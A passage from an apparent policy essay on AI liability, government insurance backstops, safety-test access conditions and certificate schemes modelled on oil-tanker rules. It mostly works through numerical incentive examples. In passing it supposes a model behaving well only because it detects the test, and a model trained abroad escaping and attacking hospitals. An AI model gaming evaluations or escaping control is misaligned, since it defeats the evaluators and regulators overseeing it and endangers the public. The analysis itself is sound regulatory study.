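*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) identifies a different weakness in liability. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, so the company has to guess how much care the court will require. If it can guess fairly precisely, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of paying, and it takes more care than society needs. If it is very uncertain, extra care changes that chance little, and it takes too little care. Frontier developers are probably very uncertain, because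 there have been no AI catastrophes from which to learn what courts require.

A known minimum standard helps because the company can be sure that no court will accept less. In the model Kolstad and colleagues use, raising the minimum always increases care. This helps when liability leaves companies careless, but does harm when they are already overcautious. The model also assumes that the regulator enforces the minimum with certainty, which is probably its least realistic assumption for AI.

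Regulation can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, under a regulator that can act only once the product is on sale. The company gains nothing by investigating, whether the expected harm is moderate or large. If it is moderate, an efficient regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so discovering the harm would only get the company fined. If it is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown and takes all the profit from any others in fines.

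Requiring a test before release could change this, because the developer would need evidence to sell anything. But the developer would also have to gain something by reporting bad results. If every serious finding ended the project, the developer would do better to run only the required tests.

### Adding a condition to the example

In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and could halve that chance by spending $0.5 billion on care. Care also reduces the damages it expects to pay, so the net cost is $0.3 billion without insurance and $0.4 billion with a free backstop that covers losses above $10 billion. Suppose that careless developers can lose access to compute or permission to release their models, and that this would cost the developer $30 billion.

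Let *c* be the chance that a careless developer fails the test, *f* the chance that a careful one fails it, and *e* the chance that officials carry out the sanction after a failure. The developer takes care if

(*c* − *f*) × *e* × $30 billion > the net cost of care

The extra chance that the test catches a careless developer, multiplied by the chance that officials then impose the sanction, therefore has to exceed 1% without insurance and about 1.3% with the backstop. If officials impose the sanction one time in ten, the test has to fail careless developers at least 10 percentage points more often than careful ones, or about 13 points with the backstop.

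The table shows what the project would be worth to a developer with the free backstop, in billions of dollars.

| Condition | Careless | Careful | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.2 | Trains carelessly |
| Fails 20% of both; sanction one time in ten | 1.0 | 0.6 | Trains carelessly |
| Fails 50% of careless and 10% of careful; sanction one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | Trains carefully |
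| Fails 50% of careless and 10% of careful; sanction every time | −13.4 | −1.8 | Gives up the project |

If careful and careless developers fail a test equally often, the test makes both projects less valuable but gives nobody a reason to take care. A test that everyone passes also gives nobody a reason to take care. A larger sanction cannot fix either test, because the incentive to take care is the sanction multiplied by the difference in failure rates between careless and careful developers, which is zero in both cases.

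In the last row, strict enforcement is too harsh because the test is inaccurate. A careful developer would face a 10% chance of losing $30 billion, so it would abandon a project worth $0.3 billion to society. If every failure led to the full sanction, careful developers would train the model only if they failed the test less than 4% of the time. A second test by different evaluators, before anyone loses access, could reduce these mistakes.

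Without a backstop, a developer with $100 billion to lose would adopt the safeguard voluntarily. With a free backstop, the safeguard would cost that developer more than it saves, as it already does for its poorer competitor, so both would need to face the same threat before adopting it.

#### Models that pass but are not worth the risk

An access condition does less to limit how many models developers train. A careful version of the project costs $0.5 billion in safeguards and still causes an expected $1 billion of harm, so society should want it only if the model is worth more than $1.5 billion. But a careful developer that expected to pass would train any model worth more than $0.7 billion without insurance, or $0.6 billion with the backstop.

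The condition would stop the developer from training the $0.3 billion model, which the free backstop made profitable to train carelessly, because adding the safeguards would make it unprofitable. It would not stop a model worth $0.65 billion, which the developer would train only because of the backstop, at an expected net cost to society of $0.85 billion. A fee of $0.9 billion per model, equal to the expected damage above $10 billion, would stop that second model, as would a limit on the number or size of training runs.

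This is a reason to charge for a backstop even if it comes with a strict safety test. A safety test is also needed if the charge doesn't depend on how careful the payer is. Trout considers compensation funds financed by a flat tax, such as the American oil spill fund, reasonable only when combined with stringent regulation.

### How the terms of the backstop change the result

The terms of the backstop determine how much work the condition has to do.

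| Feature | Effect on care | Effect on the decision to train |
|---|---|---|
| Larger retention | Rises until the retention reaches what the developer owns | Fewer marginal projects |
| Sharing losses above the retention | Rises, especially for containing an accident | Fewer marginal projects |
| Risk-priced premium | Rises if the price follows care | Fewer risky projects |
| No cover after a breach of the safety buffer | Rises if investigators can prove the breach | Careful projects become cheaper than careless ones |
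| Charges on competitors after an accident | Competitors gain a reason to watch and report | Small, because a developer cannot avoid the charge by training less |
| Expiry dates | Rises if renewal depends on the safety record | May cause a rush before the date |
| Condition before training | Can check security and plans, but not the finished model | Stops a project before most of the money is spent |
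| Condition only before release | Can test the model itself | Training and internal use may already have happened |

Raising the retention from $10 billion to $20 billion would restore the developer's incentive to its uninsured level, so the condition would need to achieve 1% instead of 1.3%. Raising it further would have no effect on this developer. Similarly, Trout thinks the prospect of damage above a certain level has little effect on safety efforts, so a high enough limit on liability would create little moral hazard.

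Loss-sharing matters most once an accident has begun. With only a $10 billion retention, the developer has no direct financial reason to stop a $10 billion accident from growing to $40 billion. If it also had to pay 20% of the damage above $10 billion, stopping the accident at $10 billion would save it $6 billion. This incentive would end at $60 billion of damage, when the developer would run out of money.

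If the premium for full cover reflected a developer's risk, taking care would be worthwhile even without an access condition. But an insurer might set the premium using the same test that decides access. If a model behaved well only because it detected the test, its developer would get both access and a lower premium.

#### Cover that depends on meeting the condition

The most useful feature may be a backstop that protects only developers who kept to their safety buffer. A careless developer would then have $20 billion at stake, and a careful one $10 billion. Care would reduce the developer's expected loss from $0.4 billion to $0.1 billion. The net cost of care would fall to $0.2 billion, which is less than without any backstop, and a chance of only about 0.7% of losing access for carelessness would be enough to make care worthwhile.

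This depends on investigators finding the breach afterwards. If they could prove it only half the time, taking care would save the developer $0.2 billion, the same as with no backstop. Developers would therefore have to keep records of their tests and restrictions somewhere they could not alter them.

The government would pay the victims either way and then recover what it could from the developer. This depends on officials going through with the recovery. The managers of some state fuel-tank funds had the power to refuse careless owners but often did not use it.

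#### Competitors, dates and timing

If each competitor had to pay $10 billion after the disaster, halving a 2% risk of it would save each one an expected $100 million. That would give competitors a reason to report a developer that was breaking the rules, making it more likely to be caught. But they would also gain customers if the regulator cut that developer off, so officials should respond to a competitor's report by inspecting the developer before they penalize it.

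Expiry dates would let officials use what they learn after a model is in use, but they would also make investment riskier. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose harm becomes clearer only after they begin but which are costly to undo. They find that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reconsider its decision. Such a commitment seems reasonable for some mergers, but permanent approval would be dangerous for an AI model, which can become riskier after release.

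The backstop and the access condition should start at the same time. If the backstop covers accidents during training but the first safety check comes just before release, the developer is protected before anyone has checked its precautions. A government that wants to test only finished models could start the backstop at release. If it also wants to cover accidents inside the company, it should require one check before training and another before the model gets access to important internal systems.

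### Proof of insurance as the condition

A government could require developers to show that they have insurance, instead of judging safety itself. Oil shipping already works this way. Under international treaties, ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance and carry a certificate from a participating state, according to the ship insurer Steamship Mutual (1999). The *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* includes a standard form for the certificate.

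In the U.S. version, officials must withhold clearance from a ship that lacks the required proof that it can pay, and they may refuse it entry or detain it, according to the statute published by GovInfo. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government may also seize a ship that operates without the proof. The U.S. Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification* explains that the aim is to make those responsible for pollution pay for cleaning it up.

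For AI, a compute provider could ask for a certificate of insurance before renting out chips for a large training run. The certificate would name the insurer, the amount insured, the models covered and the date the cover ends. The provider would only have to check a public register and suspend the work if the insurance lapsed, so it would not need to understand the safety tests. Releasing the model could require a second certificate for a larger amount.

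The certificate would prove that someone can pay up to a stated amount, not that the model is safe. Whether it made developers more careful would depend on the insurer. With a $2 billion limit, care would save the insurer only $20 million in expected claims. If the premium were $200 million, the insurer would profit from careful and careless developers alike, so it might give both a certificate. The access condition would then fail to screen out careless developers.

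An insurer without competitors might be more demanding. A government could also let insurers issue certificates only to developers that had passed an independent safety test. The insurer would then be an extra check on the test, because it may have to pay claims and so would have some reason to notice when the test was poor.

Another feature of the tanker rules would work badly for AI. Under the American statute, an owner of several ships needs proof of financial responsibility only for the ship with the highest maximum liability. That makes some sense for ships, which rarely have accidents at the same time. But copies of an AI model could all fail together, and a developer with ten different models could cause ten different disasters. If one certificate covered all its models, the developer could train another without buying more insurance.

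Requiring insurance is also easier for ports. A port that turns away one tanker can usually get its oil from another, and the tanker's owner can buy insurance. A developer might find no insurer willing to provide the required amount, in which case the rule would act as a ban. A government should therefore make sure that suitable cover exists before requiring proof of it, unless it wants a ban.

If the government itself provided the cover, a certificate would show only that the developer had joined the scheme. For it to show more, officials would need to refuse certificates to developers that failed a safety test, so they would be back to making the difficult judgement themselves.

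### When approval becomes a shield

A developer that has passed a government test may argue that it should not have to pay if its model causes harm anyway. Shavell notes that compliance with safety rules does not generally protect a company from liability, as do Kolstad and colleagues. In their models, a fairly low minimum standard can work because liability leads some companies to do more than the standard requires.

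Suppose the careful developer could halve its remaining 1% risk by spending another $40 million on a safeguard that the test does not require. Society would save $500 million. The developer would save $100 million without insurance and $50 million with the free backstop, so it would buy the safeguard in both cases. If passing the test removed its liability, the developer would save nothing and would do only what the test requires.

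One serious argument for protecting compliant companies from some liability is that courts make mistakes, and the risk of an unfair judgment can discourage companies from doing useful things. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) make this argument in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* and conclude that compliance should sometimes remove liability completely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) favour removing liability when an activity brings large benefits to others, but keeping it to discourage excessive experimentation when those benefits are small.

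AI developers could argue for a liability shield by claiming that their models bring enormous benefits to others. But a shield also requires tests good enough to replace the information that liability would otherwise draw on, and current tests of frontier models are not that good. A reasonable compromise would be to let approval protect a developer from punitive damages but leave it responsible for compensation up to the point where the backstop begins. The developer should lose even this protection if it hid a danger from the evaluators.

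### Racing to finish before a rule tightens

A developer that knows a condition will soon become stricter has a reason to start training before it does. If every training run that starts after 1 January needs $0.5 billion of extra safeguards, starting on 31 December saves the whole amount. Announcing a stricter condition could therefore bring forward the riskiest projects, because they would have needed the most work to comply. A backstop that covers only models trained before a certain date would have the same effect.

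The regulator could reduce this by applying the new rule at the next checkpoint of every run, whenever it began. Developers that planned honestly under the old rule would face requirements they had not expected, so the regulator might exempt runs registered before the new rule was announced. It would then need to stop developers from registering runs they did not seriously plan to carry out, perhaps by charging a deposit.

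Mehta proposes tying requirements to recent industry trends. This would avoid a single well-known deadline, but developers could track the same figures and anticipate a stricter requirement.

A well-timed condition can also slow a race. Figueroa and colleagues find that a company competing for a whole market investigates harms less than a monopoly would, because diverting resources to investigation weakens its position. The total amount of investigation may still be higher, since several companies are doing it. If a condition made all the leading developers pause for the same test, none would fall behind the others by being careful. That benefit would disappear if officials let one developer through early.

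### Whether officials would cut off a vital developer

The developer may not believe the $30 billion threat. If losing its models cost customers $50 million a day, a one-year ban would cost them about $18 billion, while carelessness in the example adds only $1 billion of expected harm. Officials would have good reasons not to impose the ban, and the developer would know it. Figueroa and colleagues model a similar problem, in which political and legal obstacles sometimes block a ban that lacks proof of harm.

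Smaller sanctions could work better. If the test failed careless developers 50 percentage points more often than careful ones, a $1 billion penalty imposed after every failure would raise the expected cost of carelessness by $0.5 billion. That is more than the $0.4 billion that care costs a developer with the free backstop. Neither a $1 billion fine nor a freeze on new training runs that cost about the same would threaten the company's survival.

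The commitment should hold even if officials are afraid to enforce it. Approval could end automatically unless the developer renewed it, and the compute provider could then be legally required to refuse new runs. To protect customers, the rule could leave older, tested models running. Regulators would order a full shutdown only if the danger were large enough to justify it.

The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows that officials will sometimes act against a leading developer. But they targeted two new models and lifted the last controls after 18 days, so the case is better evidence that a temporary suspension is a credible threat than that a permanent ban is. It is also little evidence of whether officials would act against carelessness that had not yet alarmed anyone.

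A backstop gives the government a new reason to enforce the rules, because the government would pay for a failure. Under the free backstop, each careless developer adds $0.9 billion to the government's expected costs. After an accident, though, the government might want the company to survive so that it could repay some of the money. The agency that recovers the debt should therefore not decide whether the company may keep using its models.

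Rules can also change with each administration. Mehta points out that American officials tightened the process for designating systemically important financial companies in 2023 and proposed partly reversing that change in 2026. A developer considering a safeguard whose benefits take years to appear would take such changes into account. Putting the access condition and the backstop in the same law might help, if repealing the condition also ended the backstop. Developers that valued the backstop would then have a reason to defend the condition too.

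### Moving abroad

A developer may be able to escape the sanction by using another country's compute. If it could recover 60% of what it would lose, exclusion would cost it $12 billion instead of $30 billion. To deter carelessness, the extra chance of catching a careless developer, multiplied by the chance that the sanction is carried out, would then have to reach 2.5% without insurance or 3.3% with the backstop. If sanctions were carried out one time in ten, the test would need to fail careless developers 25 or 33 percentage points more often than careful ones.

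The free backstop would do little to keep the developer from moving abroad. It saves a careful developer an expected $0.1 billion on the project, but taking care costs $0.5 billion. Access to customers is worth more to the developer than the backstop. Ports can refuse an uninsured tanker from any country, and a country with a large market could similarly require foreign developers to meet the same safety and insurance conditions as domestic ones before selling there.

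Such a rule would not apply to a company that trained a model abroad and used it only inside its own business. If that model escaped, it could still attack hospitals in the country whose rules its developer had avoided. Preventing this would require an agreement with the country that hosts the compute, or control over the chips that country needs.
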